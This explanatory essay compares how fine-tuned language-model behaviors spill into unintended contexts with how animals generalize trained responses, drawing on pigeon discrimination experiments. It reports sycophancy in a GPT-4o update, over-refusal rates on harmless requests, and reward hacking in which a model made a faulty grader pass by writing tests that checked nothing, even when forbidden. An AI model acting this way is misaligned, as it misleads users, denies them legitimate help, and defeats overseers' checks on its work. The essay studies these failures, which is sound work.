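# Why fine-tuned behaviors spill into the wrong contexts, and what discrimination training suggests

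## Fine-tuning and operant conditioning in brief

Fine-tuning is the further training of a language model that can already predict text. Developers use it to give the model particular behaviors, such as answering questions directly, keeping a friendly tone or refusing dangerous requests. A behavior taught in one setting often appears in others. A model rewarded for jokes in casual chat may joke in a reply about a funeral, and a model that has learned to refuse requests for poisons may refuse a question about rat traps. The behavior developers mean to teach is the target behavior, the setting where they teach it is the training context, and its appearance where they did not want it is spillover.

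Since the 1940s, psychologists have studied a similar problem in animals, measuring how far a trained response spreads to new situations and looking for ways to limit that spread. Much of this research belongs to operant conditioning, the study of how the consequences of an action change how often an animal performs it. How much of this research applies to language models depends on how the two kinds of training work.

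### What a language model puts out

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a sequence of tokens, it computes a probability for every token that could come next. A program draws one token from that distribution, adds it to the sequence and runs the model again, until a token comes up that marks the end of the reply. The probability of a whole reply is therefore a product, which *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) gives in this form:

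π(a | s) = π(a₁ | s) × π(a₂ | s, a₁) × π(a₃ | s, a₁, a₂) × …

Here s is the prompt, a is the reply, a₁, a₂ and a₃ are its first three tokens, and π is the "policy", the reinforcement learning term for whatever chooses the outputs. A reply of three tokens with probabilities 0.5, 0.8 and 0.9 has a probability of 0.36. We can therefore describe a model's behavior in terms of rates. Saying that a model jokes means that, for some range of prompts, joking replies together have a high probability. Since each token's probability depends on all the tokens before it, a small change in the odds of the opening words can greatly change the rest of the reply. For example, a refusal is very likely after "I'm sorry, but".

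Before fine-tuning, a language model only continues text. Lambert's (2025) textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* compares two models' responses to the prompt "The president of the united states in 2006 was". Llama 3.1 405B Base, an untuned model from Meta, named George W. Bush and then continued with text about the governor of Florida, an executive order, a treaty on plant varieties and the calendar for 2009. Tülu 3 405B, a fine-tuned model, answered in two sentences.

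A chat with a fine-tuned model is still one sequence of tokens. Software wraps each message in special marker tokens that show whose message it is, joins the messages in order, and adds a final marker that opens the assistant's turn. The first message can be a system prompt, which contains instructions that the developer writes and the user normally does not see. Developers use system prompts to supply facts such as the date or to correct a behavior. In Lambert's example, the system prompt asks for a friendly chatbot that always answers in the style of a pirate. The model receives these instructions as text at the front of the same sequence, so they affect the reply only by changing the probabilities of later tokens.

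### Three kinds of fine-tuning

The model turns the sequence into probabilities using its weights, a very large set of numbers (405 billion in the Llama model above). Fine-tuning changes the weights in many small steps, and its three main kinds differ in what the steps are meant to achieve.

Supervised fine-tuning uses demonstrations, which are prompts paired with good replies written by a person or another model. Each training step raises the probability of the demonstrated reply, token by token. An untuned model that receives the question "What is the capital of France?" may continue with the same question about Germany and Italy. A demonstration pairs the question with the sentence "The capital of France is Paris." Trainers usually leave the prompt's tokens out of the calculation, so the model learns to produce answers rather than users' questions. OpenAI trained InstructGPT, the 2022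 model that set the pattern for later ones, on about 10,000 demonstrations, and Tülu 3 was trained on about a million. Each demonstration includes a reply to imitate but no reply to avoid.

Preference optimization uses pairs. For one prompt there are two replies, and a judge marks the better one. Lambert offers a user who is panicking about a presentation the next day. One reply tells the user to practice, sleep and stop overthinking it; the other first says that this sounds stressful, then suggests one practice run and some rest. If the judge prefers the warmer reply, training widens the gap between the two. The best-known method, direct preference optimization (DPO), does so by minimizing this quantity:

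−log σ( β log [π(y⁺ | x) / π₀(y⁺ | x)] − β log [π(y⁻ | x) / π₀(y⁻ | x)] )

In this formula, x is the prompt, y⁺ the better reply, y⁻ the worse one, π the model in training and π₀ a frozen copy made before training. The function σ maps any number to the range from 0 to 1, and β controls how far the pair moves the model from the copy. The quantity falls when the better reply becomes more likely relative to the worse one than it was at the start. This can happen even if both replies become less likely, as long as the worse one's probability drops by a larger factor, so some trainers add a term to keep the better reply's probability up.

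In the presentation example, the warmer reply is about twice as long as the blunt one, so a preference for it could reflect a preference for warmth, length, or both. The pair also gives no information about where warmth is out of place.

Reinforcement learning fine-tunes a language model using scores for its replies. Commonly, these scores come from a reward model, a second model that trainers first fit to a large set of human preferences. This method is called reinforcement learning from human feedback. The reward model assigns each reply a number r, such that the chance of a judge preferring reply 1 to reply 2 is σ(r₁ − r₂), where σ is the logistic function. A one-point lead corresponds to a 73% chance, and a two-point lead to 88%. The language model then writes several replies to each prompt, the reward model scores them, and the update makes the tokens of high-scoring replies more likely.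 Suppose the prompts ask for birthday toasts, and the reward model scores toasts with a pun one point higher than toasts without. After the first update, puns are slightly more common, so the next batch contains more of them to reward, and they become more common still. For mathematics and code, a program that checks the answer can replace the reward model.

The score normally covers the whole reply. *Alignment Fine-Tuning*, an essay by a neuroscientist who has trained rats and mice for 20 years, compares this to rewarding an animal only at the end of a trial, when it may be unclear which of several actions earned the food. Animal trainers avoid this problem by sounding a click or beep at the moment of the right action, and the essay suggests that the equivalent is to give feedback on single tokens or segments.

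Reinforcement learning can change a model a great deal, so trainers usually penalize it for departing from the earlier model. With this KL penalty, the model maximizes its reward minus β times the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far its probability distribution over replies is from the earlier model's. A larger β keeps the model closer to its starting point. The penalty is calculated only on prompts in the training set, so it does not include changes in the model's replies to other prompts.

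### One set of weights for every context

That omission matters because the model uses the same weights in every context. Training on toasts changes weights that also produce condolences, tax advice and code. The model can still reply differently in different contexts because the input differs, but the trainer cannot edit the replies in one context and be certain that the rest will stay the same.

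Lambert describes an experiment in which Chu and colleagues (2025) trained a model to follow a route through city streets from written instructions, with its moves expressed as compass directions such as north and east. They then tested it on the same kind of task with moves expressed as left and right. In this second format, the model took 80.8% of the steps correctly before training and 1.3% after supervised fine-tuning on compass directions. It had learned a fixed mapping from phrases to compass directions, and it kept using that mapping when compass directions were no longer valid answers.

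Shared weights do not make such a result inevitable, though. In the same experiment, reinforcement learning on compass directions raised accuracy in the left-and-right format to 91.8%. Tülu 3's reinforcement learning stage used only mathematics prompts, and the model kept its abilities on a broad set of other tasks. Training in one context can worsen performance in another, improve it or leave it about the same, and we cannot predict which from shared weights alone.

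### A pigeon and a lit key

The psychologist B. F. Skinner described the standard animal experiment in *The Experimental Analysis of Behavior* (American Scientist, 1957). A hungry pigeon stands in a closed box, facing a small translucent disk called the key. A peck at the key closes an electric circuit, which can bring a tray of grain within reach for about four seconds. Lamps behind the key can light it in various colors.

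The peck is the response, and Skinner measured its rate as a practical stand-in for its probability. The grain is the reward, or reinforcer, which is a consequence that makes the response more frequent. One delivery of grain right after a peck is enough to raise the rate. If the experimenter then disconnects the tray, the rate falls back to its original level or below it. This decline is called extinction, and it can be slow. One bird in the American Scientist article had grown used to earning grain only once in 900 pecks, and pecked 73,000 times in the first four and a half hours after the grain stopped.

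The light on the key is the cue. It changes the probability of a peck because of what pecking has produced under that light before, rather than forcing a peck as a puff of air forces a blink. Skinner and his colleague Charles Ferster trained a single pigeon with a different rule for each color. On red, the bird got grain for the first peck after six minutes; on green, for every sixtieth peck; and on yellow, only for pecks that followed a six-second pause. It learned to speed up gradually through each interval on red, peck fast on green, and peck slowly and steadily on yellow. In one experiment, a bird learned nine such performances and kept them separate, each under its own pattern on the key. One brain produced all nine, much as one set of weights produces a model's behavior under many system prompts.

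Discrimination training is animal researchers' main tool for narrowing a response. The experimenter rewards the response in the presence of one cue, called S+, but not in the presence of another, called S−, so that it comes to occur only with S+. In the simplest case, S+ is a lit key and S− is a dark one. *Systematic Analysis of Pigeons' Discrimination of Pixelated Stimuli* describes a preparatory stage of this kind, in which one of two keys was lit at a time and only pecks at the lit key brought food. Some experimenters also penalize responses to S−. In *Symmetry recognition by pigeons*, S+ was a symmetric pattern and S− an asymmetric one, and a peck at the asymmetric pattern set off a beep and five seconds of darkness.

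Operant conditioning differs from the classical conditioning that Ivan Pavlov studied in dogs. Pavlov's food arrived whatever the dog did, while in operant conditioning the outcome depends on the action (*a primer on operant conditioning*). Some of a pigeon's response to a lit key comes from the pairing of light with food, rather than from the reward for pecking. Lewon and Domjan (2026), in *Toward a Modern View of Pavlovian Conditioning in Applied Behavior Analysis*, describe an experiment in which Brown and Jenkins lit the key and then delivered grain whether or not the bird pecked. Of 70 pigeons, 68 pecked the key at least once in 160 trials. Williams and Williams withheld the grain whenever the bird pecked. All ten birds trained under this rule from the start began pecking, and nine kept pecking even though doing so lost them food.

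With that caution, the two vocabularies line up as follows.

| Operant conditioning | Fine-tuning |
|---|---|
| Cue: the light on the key | Context: the system prompt, the type of request |
| Response: a peck | Behavior: a joke, an agreement, a refusal |
| Reward: grain | Training signal: a demonstration, a preference, a score |
| S+: the cue with which pecking earns grain | The training context |
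| S−: the cue with which it does not | A context where training favors some other reply |

The comparison in the third row is the loosest. Grain can only strengthen a peck the bird has already made, and a reward score likewise works only on replies the model has already written. A demonstration, however, can train the model toward a reply it would hardly ever have produced, which has no equivalent in the pigeon's training. Extinction has no row. A pigeon goes on learning when the grain stops, but a model's weights, as *Alignment Fine-Tuning* notes, are generally fixed once it is in use, so a behavior doesn't fade just because nobody rewards it any longer.

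The same essay lists "over-generalization" among the problems of animal training, with the example of a dog that sits at any spoken command. It says trainers correct this by presenting the most similar wrong cue in the same session and rewarding a different behavior when it is given. Its only sentence on how this applies to fine-tuning is "This seems self-evident." That may be right, but a table of matching terms cannot establish it. The test is whether models respond to a given arrangement of cues and rewards as pigeons do.

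## What counts as a behavior in the wrong context

In a pigeon experiment, the experimenter decides beforehand which cues make a peck a mistake. A language model has no such short list of cues, since its contexts include anything a user might type. To compare models with pigeons, we first need a definition of misplaced behavior that two people could apply to the same reply and reach the same result.

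To count as spillover, a behavior has to be the target behavior or a recognizable form of it. The training also has to have caused it. If a model joked in 5% of its condolence letters before it was trained on birthday toasts and still jokes in 5% of them afterwards, those jokes aren't spillover. Finally, the trainers must not have wanted the behavior in that context. This rules out some contexts outside the training context, since trainers who reward jokes in birthday toasts will probably want them in wedding toasts too. Fine-tuning would be of little use if behaviors didn't spread this way, because no training set covers every request.

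### Humor: OpenAI's goblins

In November 2025, after OpenAI released GPT-5.1, users complained that the model was oddly overfamiliar. OpenAI looked into its verbal habits, and a safety researcher who had seen a few mentions of goblins and gremlins in its replies asked colleagues to check those words too. According to OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026), use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% after the launch, and use of "gremlin" by 52%. The increases did not look alarming at the time. With GPT-5.4, a few months later, mentions of the creatures became so much more common that OpenAI investigated again.

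This time, OpenAI found that mentions of "goblin" clustered in responses written with "Nerdy", one of the personalities ChatGPT users could choose. Nerdy's system prompt told the model to be a playful, wise mentor who would "undercut pretension through playful use of language". Nerdy produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of "goblin", so the word appeared about 78 times as often per response with Nerdy as without it. Still, a third of all mentions came from conversations where the user had not chosen Nerdy.

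The system prompt explained some of the whimsy, and a reward signal meant to encourage the Nerdy style during reinforcement learning explained more. OpenAI used Codex, its coding tool, to help compare replies containing "goblin" or "gremlin" with replies to the same tasks that contained neither word. In 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI audited, the Nerdy reward tended to score the replies with those words higher, which nobody had planned.

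OpenAI applied that reward only when the Nerdy prompt was present, but during training, mentions rose by nearly the same proportion in samples without the prompt as in samples with it. This is the best evidence of spillover in the episode because OpenAI measured the habit while the model was learning it.

There was also a feedback loop. OpenAI reuses some of the replies that models write during reinforcement learning as demonstrations for supervised fine-tuning. Some of the rewarded replies mentioned goblins, so some demonstrations did too, and a model trained on them produced still more. A search of GPT-5.5's demonstrations found many goblins and gremlins, along with suspicious numbers of raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons, although most mentions of frogs were legitimate. If such demonstrations come without the Nerdy prompt, they directly teach a model to mention goblins in contexts where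 nobody intended it, and the model doesn't have to generalize from Nerdy. OpenAI doesn't estimate how much of the spread came from this loop.

OpenAI's fixes had mixed results. It retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, and mentions of creatures dropped. It also removed the reward signal and filtered creature words out of its training data. But GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found the cause, and it used those words more than GPT-5.4 had, even though it never offered Nerdy. For Codex, OpenAI used a written instruction instead, which doesn't change the model's weights. The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious* quotes the instruction, which tells the model never to mention goblins, five other named creatures or any other animal unless "absolutely and unambiguously relevant" to the user's query.

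The episode fits the definition, except that OpenAI wanted to teach playful language, and goblins were only a form that playful language took under this reward. The reward was therefore already faulty within the Nerdy context, because it favored a verbal tic over playfulness in general. The spillover was the tic's appearance in conversations outside that context.

### Agreeableness: a withdrawn update and a warmth experiment

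A year before the goblin report, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o because the model had become sycophantic, meaning it agreed with and praised users when the facts didn't justify it. The company finished rolling out the update on Friday, April 25, 2025. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a model that also validated users' doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. The problem was clear by Sunday, and OpenAI changed the system prompt that night. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

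The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone. One added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Users sometimes prefer agreeable answers, and OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy. Before launch, automated evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model liked it. Some expert testers said it felt slightly off, but none of the tests required for launch measured sycophancy, and OpenAI released the update. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much attention to short-term feedback and called the resulting replies "overly supportive but disingenuous".

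The definition fits this case less well. OpenAI wanted a supportive model, but not one that supported mistaken beliefs and rash plans. However, the training had no separate context comparable to the Nerdy prompt. The thumbs ratings came from ChatGPT conversations in general, presumably including some in which a user was pleased to hear that a bad plan was good. In those conversations, training rewarded sycophancy directly where it was unwanted, so the behavior didn't have to spread from another context. Other ratings must have rewarded appropriate support, and a habit learned from those could have spilled over. OpenAI's account doesn't distinguish between these two explanations.

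Any such sorting must distinguish welcome agreement from sycophancy. In *When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy*, Li, Barry and colleagues (2026) propose calling a reply sycophantic when three conditions hold: the user expresses a belief, preference or self-image; the reply moves toward it; and in doing so the reply loses something it should have kept, such as factual grounding, a needed correction or a fair statement of uncertainty. Sympathy for a student who failed an exam meets at most the first two conditions. Telling the student that the exam was unfair, without evidence, meets all three. The researchers have so far tried the rule only in a 48-item pilot.

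Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) ran a controlled experiment in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*. They had GPT-4o rewrite all 3,667 replies from 1,617 real ChatGPT conversations in a warmer style while keeping each reply's meaning and facts. They then used supervised fine-tuning to train five models on the rewritten replies, and compared each model's answers to factual questions before and after training.

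Before warmth training, error rates ranged from 4% to 35%, depending on the model and the test. The training raised them by 8.6 percentage points on medical questions, 8.4 on questions that invite common falsehoods, 5.4 on conspiracy theories and 4.9 on trivia. The average increase was 7.4 points. (The article's abstract gives a range of 10 to 30 points, more than any of these task averages.) The gap between warm and original models grew to 11.9 points when the user also mentioned feeling sad, and was 11 points when the user volunteered a wrong answer, such as that the capital of France is London.

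Several checks point to warmth itself as the cause. Three of the models went through the same training with replies rewritten to be cold (direct, concise and neutral). The changes in their error rates ranged from a 3-point rise to a 13-point fall. The warm models did about as well as before on general tests of knowledge and mathematics, except for the smallest, which lost 8.6 points on the knowledge test. They wrote shorter replies than the originals, but adjusting for length only reduced the average increase in error rate from 7.4 points to 7.0. Asking a model without the warmth training to be warm, through its system prompt, had a similar but weaker and less consistent effect.

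The training replies covered factual, technical, creative and other requests in equal shares, so the experimenters wanted warmth everywhere, and the warmth they got is not spillover. However, their instructions for warmth included validating language, and they had told GPT-4o to keep the facts intact. When a warm model confirms a user's false belief, it carries validation into a context where the experimenters did not want it, which is spillover. The extra errors on plain questions are not spillover, because the user had stated no belief to validate. The training must have brought out some behavior other than the one it demonstrated.

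### Refusal of harmless requests

Refusal is easier to test, because researchers can write requests that look dangerous but aren't, and count how many a model declines. These refusals are called over-refusal, and how common they are depends heavily on the requests.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 reports results on the company's own harmless prompts about sensitive subjects, in seven languages. Jordan (2026), in *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models*, screened six models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google on public test sets, including XSTest, an early set of 250 handwritten prompts, and the newer FalseReject. Weidener, Brkić and colleagues (2026), in *RefusalBench*, asked 19 models for help designing proteins. A third of their prompts are harmless and concern human proteins with no known link to weapons or disease outbreaks. *AOR-Bench*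 (2026) tests models that take spoken requests.

| Harmless requests | Models | Share refused |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's own, September 2026 | Claude Fable 5.1 | 0% without a system prompt, 0.34% on claude.ai |
| XSTest, August 2026 | Six models | 0.4% to 2.8% |
| FalseReject, August 2026 | The same six | 15.2% to 45.2% |
| Protein design, May 2026 | 19 models | 0% to 91.5%, with 20.0% overall |
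| Spoken requests, June 2026 | Qwen3-Omni, MiMo-V2-Omni | 48.8%, 45.4% |

Current models have nearly stopped refusing older trick questions, where a harmless request contains an alarming word, but they still refuse many harmless requests in specialized or newly written sets.

A high refusal rate doesn't show that safety training caused the refusals unless we also know the rate before training. *Efficient Safety Alignment of Language Models via Latent Personality Traits* (2026) reports both rates for OR-Bench-Hard, a set of 1,000 harmless prompts chosen because widely used models tend to refuse them. The starting model refused 53% of the prompts. It refused 66% after being trained to reject undesirable descriptions of itself, and 99% when trained instead with a rival method, LAT. Another model graded the replies, so the exact rates are less reliable than the large difference between the methods.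 Anthropic's coding tests show a milder version of this tradeoff. Anthropic reports that Claude Sonnet 5 refuses malicious requests much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6 did, but also refuses more harmless ones.

Some refusals come from a classifier, a separate filter that developers often run alongside the language model to block requests or replies in risky fields. Anthropic switched off its production filters for the figures in the table, and without them the earlier Claude Fable 5 had refused only 0.01% of the harmless prompts when it had no system prompt. In independent tests of the released product, described in *Claude’s Benchmark Problems*, the same model scored 93.18% on a set of graduate-level science questions when a second model answered whatever it refused, and 55.56% when refusals counted as failures. Jordan also found that most of Claude Opus 5's refusals on OR-Bench-Hard were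 classifier blocks. A filter's false alarms can annoy users just as much, but they aren't evidence of how a fine-tuned behavior spreads.

The same doubt applies to a comparison in RefusalBench. Refusals of harmless protein requests rose from 32.9% with Claude Opus 4.5 to 76.6% with Opus 4.7. A trained refusal may have spread from one version to the next, but a separate filter could also explain the rise, because Weidener and colleagues could only test Anthropic's service as a whole. They note that nearly all of its refusals cite safety policy, which is consistent with a filter that returns a few standard messages.

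### Narrowness

Spillover can be slight or severe, and comparing methods of limiting it requires a number. Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, supply one. Take a model trained to show some behavior under one system prompt, t, and test it under that prompt and under n others. Write B(c) for the rate of the behavior under prompt c. Then

narrowness = B(t) − [B(c₁) + B(c₂) + … + B(cₙ)] / n

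The other prompts exclude any that explicitly ask for the behavior, because a model that jokes when asked is not joking in the wrong context. Suppose a model jokes in 60% of its replies under the training prompt, and in 70%, 50%, 30% and 10% under four other prompts. Those four average 40%, so narrowness is 60 − 40 = 20 points.

Zhao and colleagues imitated the goblin episode on two small models. They trained each model on varied questions whose answers all contained the word "goblin", always under the system prompt "You are a helpful assistant". They also trained the models on examples of reward hacking, which here means code that passes the tests the model can see but fails the hidden ones.

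| Model and behavior | Training prompt | Other prompts | Narrowness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, goblins | 56.0% | 39.4% | 16.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, goblins | 60.1% | 50.5% | 9.6 |
| Qwen3-4B, reward hacking | 69.0% | 69.5% | −0.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, reward hacking | 87.9% | 87.1% | 0.8 |

Reward hacking was no more limited to its training prompt than if there had been no particular prompt. The goblin behavior was slightly more limited to its training prompt.

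The formula gives a narrowness of one point both to a model with rates of 90% and 89% and to a model that has barely learned the behavior, with rates of 3% and 2%. As Zhao and colleagues point out, low narrowness therefore indicates spread only when the behavior is strong in both places. The average can also hide differences between prompts. In the joking example, one of the four other prompts produced more jokes than the training prompt did. The formula also leaves out rates from before training, so it cannot by itself show whether the model learned the behavior in training or already had it.

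Narrowness, the difference between the two rates, can also mislead when both rates grow in proportion. Suppose goblins appear in 8% of Nerdy replies and 0.1% of others, and both rates then double, in line with the pattern OpenAI reported. Narrowness rises from 7.9 percentage points to 15.8, so the behavior counts as more specific to its context, even though users outside that context now see goblins twice as often. For rare behaviors, it is safer to report both rates than only their difference.

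The formula also leaves out what the trainers wanted. RefusalBench partly accounts for this with Youden's J, which is the refusal rate on requests involving dangerous toxins and pathogens minus the rate on harmless requests. Opus 4.5 scored 67 points and Opus 4.7 scored 23, because the older version already refused every dangerous request and the newer one could only add refusals of harmless ones. xAI's Grok 4.20 scored highest, at 79 points, refusing 82% of the dangerous requests and 3% of the harmless ones. The trainers' intention is still debatable, since the requests about toxins are also framed as legitimate research, and a developer might want its model to help with some of them.

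### Problems that resemble spillover

Under-generalization is the opposite fault, in which the behavior fails to appear where the trainers wanted it. Claude Fable 5.1 refused none of Anthropic's harmless prompts when it had no system prompt, but it mishandled about 5% of the harmful ones. In one case it declined to give the dose for an injection, then explained in detail how to make an injection safer. Its refusal covered only the request as worded, while Anthropic's deliberately strict grading also counted the related information as harmful. High narrowness can be a symptom of under-generalization. For example, a refusal that appears in 90% of replies under the training prompt and 10% elsewhere has a narrowness of 80 points, which is a problem if the trainers wanted it everywhere.

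Reward hacking is behavior that earns reward without achieving what the reward was for, so it is wrong even in the training context. In another experiment by Zhao and colleagues, Qwen3-4B learned to program by reinforcement learning from a faulty grader. The grader accepted any solution that included its own test function, as long as the function ran without an error, so a test that checked nothing received full reward. The model never cheated this way before training. Afterwards, it did so in 49.8% of its solutions under the training prompt and 53.6% under a prompt that forbade it. The cheating spread, but confining it to the training prompt would not have helped the trainers, who needed a better grader. The goblin episode involved both a faulty reward and true spillover, so OpenAI had to fix the reward and clean up the data.

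Training one behavior sometimes brings out a different one, as when training for warmth led to wrong answers on plain factual questions. A more extreme case is emergent misalignment, where a model trained to write insecure code starts to express disturbing views on other subjects. Measuring only where the trained behavior appears would miss these effects. A developer could find that warmth had reached exactly the intended contexts and never notice the medical errors. Detecting such effects requires separate tests for the other behaviors. Showing that the content of the training caused them also requires a comparison, such as training a model to be cold instead.

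### A joke that some users welcome

Suppose two patients ask a medical chatbot about the side effects of chemotherapy, and one mentions the silly name they have given their tumor. The chatbot gives both patients an accurate answer that includes a gentle joke about hair loss. The patient who named the tumor laughs, but the other is hurt.

Whether a joke counts as spillover depends on the trainers' rule, and can't be determined from the reply alone. If the rule was that answers about illness contain no jokes, both jokes are spillover, including the one the first patient liked. If the rule was to follow the user's tone, only the joke to the second patient is. The rule also determines what a trainer would have to reward. Under a ban, the topic of illness is an S− for joking, while under the tone rule the user's own joke is the S+ and illness makes no difference. A rule such as "be playful when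 appropriate" doesn't decide the case, so two people could grade the same reply differently without either being wrong.

Asking users whether they liked a reply doesn't replace a rule. The people who tried the sycophantic GPT-4o liked it, but OpenAI still judged it a failure because its Model Spec, a public description of how its models should behave, discourages sycophancy. A rule can still allow for users' tastes. OpenAI acknowledges that some people find the goblins delightful, and it published a command that runs Codex without the instruction against them, so a goblin in a session started with that command is no longer in the wrong context.

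The definition depends on what trainers intend, which others may object to. Anthropic says its cybersecurity filters for Fable 5.1 will continue to block some harmless uses because it chose a wide safety margin for a more capable model. If it had trained the model itself to refuse that broadly, the same refusals would count as errors on a benchmark, but not as spillover by Anthropic's standard, because it expected and accepted them. A programmer with a harmless request would still be refused, and would have to dispute Anthropic's choice of margin, since better training toward the same goal would produce the same refusal.

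## How trained responses spread in animals, and how discrimination training narrows them

Narrowness averages over every context outside the training prompt. Animal researchers usually measure each context separately. They train a response to one cue, test it with cues that differ from the trained one by known amounts, and plot the strength of the response against the size of the difference. The resulting curve is called a generalization gradient. Pavlov found an early example in dogs. Dinsmoor recounts in *Stimulus Control* (1995) that after a dog had been trained to salivate when touched at one spot on its skin, touches at other spots also made it salivate, and it produced more saliva the closer they were to the trained spot.

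### The color gradient in pigeons

Norman Guttman and Harry Kalish published the standard version of the experiment in 1956. They trained pigeons to peck at a key lit with a single wavelength of light, which was 530 nanometers (green) for some birds and 550, 580 or 600 (yellow-green to orange) for others. Pecking earned grain at unpredictable moments, about once a minute on average. This schedule makes it possible to test many cues because, as Dinsmoor notes, a response that has been rewarded only occasionally persists for a long time after the rewards stop. Guttman and Kalish then stopped the grain, lit the key with eleven different wavelengths in a mixed order, and counted the pecks at each.

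The birds pecked most at the wavelength that had earned them grain. They still pecked often at colors 10 nanometers away, but hardly at all at colors more than about 50 nanometers away. Plotted against wavelength, their pecking formed a smooth, roughly symmetrical curve shaped like a tent or a bell. The width of such a curve shows how far the response has spread to other cues, and its steepness shows how sharply the animal distinguishes between them. *Olfactory Generalization in Detector Dogs* applies this interpretation to the odors that working dogs learn to find.

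A gradient can look steeper or shallower depending on whether researchers plot the number of pecks at each cue or each cue's share of the total. *Attention & Categorization*, a textbook chapter on this research, warns that the two scales sometimes give different results. A gradient's narrowness can similarly mislead when two response rates rise or fall together.

A pigeon trained to peck at one color will also peck at neighboring colors, apparently even when it can see the difference. Pigeons tell wavelengths apart better in some parts of the spectrum than in others. If they pecked at neighboring colors because they mistook them for the trained one, pecking should fall off steeply where they tell colors apart well and gradually where they don't. But Guttman and Kalish found that the response gradients around the four training wavelengths had much the same form.

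### Automatic spread or learned slope

Two schools of psychologists disagreed about what causes the slope. Clark Hull and Kenneth Spence held that the response spreads automatically, without further learning. On their account, rewarding a response to one cue builds a tendency to respond, called excitation, which extends to other cues in proportion to their physical similarity to the first. Pavlov had held a similar view, and explained the spread by proposing that similar cues excite neighboring places in the brain and that activity spreads from one place to the next.

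Hull and Spence explained discrimination by adding a second gradient. In their account, withholding reward at S−, the unrewarded cue, builds inhibition, which also spreads to similar cues. The animal's response to any cue is the excitation at that cue minus the inhibition. Spence used this subtraction to explain transposition, in which an animal that has learned to choose the larger of two squares goes on to choose the larger of two new ones, even if the smaller of the new pair is the square that used to earn food. The National Academy of Sciences memoir *Kenneth Wartinbee Spence* (2024) describes this derivation as the start of Spence's main contribution to psychology.

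Karl Lashley and Marjorie Wade rejected this account in 1946. They argued that an animal that has earned food at only one color has learned nothing about color as such, because it has never met two colors with different outcomes. It should therefore respond equally to all colors, producing a flat gradient. In their view, a slope appears only after the animal has compared cues along the dimension and learned that they lead to different outcomes.

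If Hull and Spence were right, every trained response would be somewhat narrow from the start, and discrimination training would only have to narrow it further to confine it to the intended context. If Lashley and Wade were right, rewarding a response in one context would not narrow it along any dimension the learner had not yet learned to use.

Guttman and Kalish's pigeons produced a slope without an S−, which supports Hull and Spence but doesn't settle the matter. The pigeons had seen colored objects all their lives, some of which were food and some of which weren't, so they could have learned that color matters before the experiment. A fairer test needed a dimension that had never been related to a pigeon's food.

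### Tones with and without an S−

Jenkins and Harrison (1960) trained one group of pigeons to peck at a lit key while a 1,000 Hz tone sounded. The tone was on whenever pecking could earn grain, so the birds never had to learn whether to peck without it. In later tests with tones from 300 to 3,500 Hz, the birds pecked about equally at every pitch, as Lashley and Wade's argument predicts.

Another group was trained with the same key and tone, but also had trials in which the key was lit, no tone sounded and pecking earned nothing. These birds heard only one pitch in training, like the birds with the flat gradient. In the test, however, they pecked most at 1,000 Hz and less and less at tones further away in either direction.

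Jenkins and Harrison (1962), in *Generalization Gradients of Inhibition Following Auditory Discrimination Learning*, then moved the unrewarded tone (S−) much closer to the rewarded one. Pecking earned grain at 1,000 Hz but not at 950 Hz, and the birds came to concentrate their pecking in a much narrower band near 1,000 Hz.

| Training | S− | Gradient across pitch |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 Hz tone whenever grain is available | None | Flat |
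| 1,000 Hz tone or silence | Silence | Peak at the trained tone |
| 1,000 Hz tone or 950 Hz tone | A neighboring tone | Much steeper peak |

Poor hearing can't explain the flat gradient, because pigeons that learned to separate 950 from 1,000 Hz must hear differences far smaller than those in the test. A defender of Hull and Spence can explain it by competition between cues rather than by learned dimensions. For the birds with the flat gradient, the lights in the box signaled grain just as reliably as the tone did, so the tone may never have gained any control over pecking, and changing its pitch would then make no difference. The practical advice is the same under this explanation, since the remedy for such competition is also to present the other cues without the tone and withhold the grain.

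### What a distant S− and a nearby S− each teach

Pigeons trained with silence as their S− learned nothing about which pitches bring no grain, because silence has no pitch, yet they still responded less to pitches that were far from the trained one. Dinsmoor states the general finding that experimenters can steepen a gradient without giving different rewards at any two points on the dimension they test. His explanation is that animals look at or listen to a cue more when it signals whether a reward is available, and stop when it no longer does. A bird that listens for the tone to find out whether pecking will bring grain also hears the tone's pitch.

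A bird trained with an unrewarded 950 Hz tone can learn that the reward stops somewhere between 950 and 1,000 Hz. A bird trained against silence can't learn this, and the range is so small that it would respond heavily throughout. Hull and Spence would explain the steeper peak by subtraction, with inhibition around 950 Hz reducing the excitation on one side of 1,000 Hz.

Jenkins and Harrison tested whether the subtraction works. They needed to measure inhibition by itself, which is difficult when S+ and S− lie on the same scale, because every test tone is then closer to one or the other. So they made a pure tone the S− and used white noise or silence as the S+. Every pitch was equally far from S+, so any differences in pecking between pitches had to come from S−. The birds pecked least near the unrewarded tone, but the dip was broad and shallow. Subtracting such a dip from a nearly flat curve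 leaves it nearly flat. The peak after training with neighboring tones was far too sharp for that, and they concluded that no plausible gradient of inhibition could account for it. Training with two close tones must change how the bird uses pitch, in addition to suppressing its response to one of them.

A trainer should therefore choose an S− to suit the problem. If the S− only lacks the special cue, responding falls off moderately in every direction from S+, which may be enough when the unwanted contexts are very unlike the training context. Only a close S− will separate S+ from contexts that resemble it. But a close S− can also move the peak of responding off S+, as Hanson reported in 1959, and animals make many errors while learning the discrimination. "Errorless" methods try to prevent these errors by introducing S− gradually.

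### Rearing experiments

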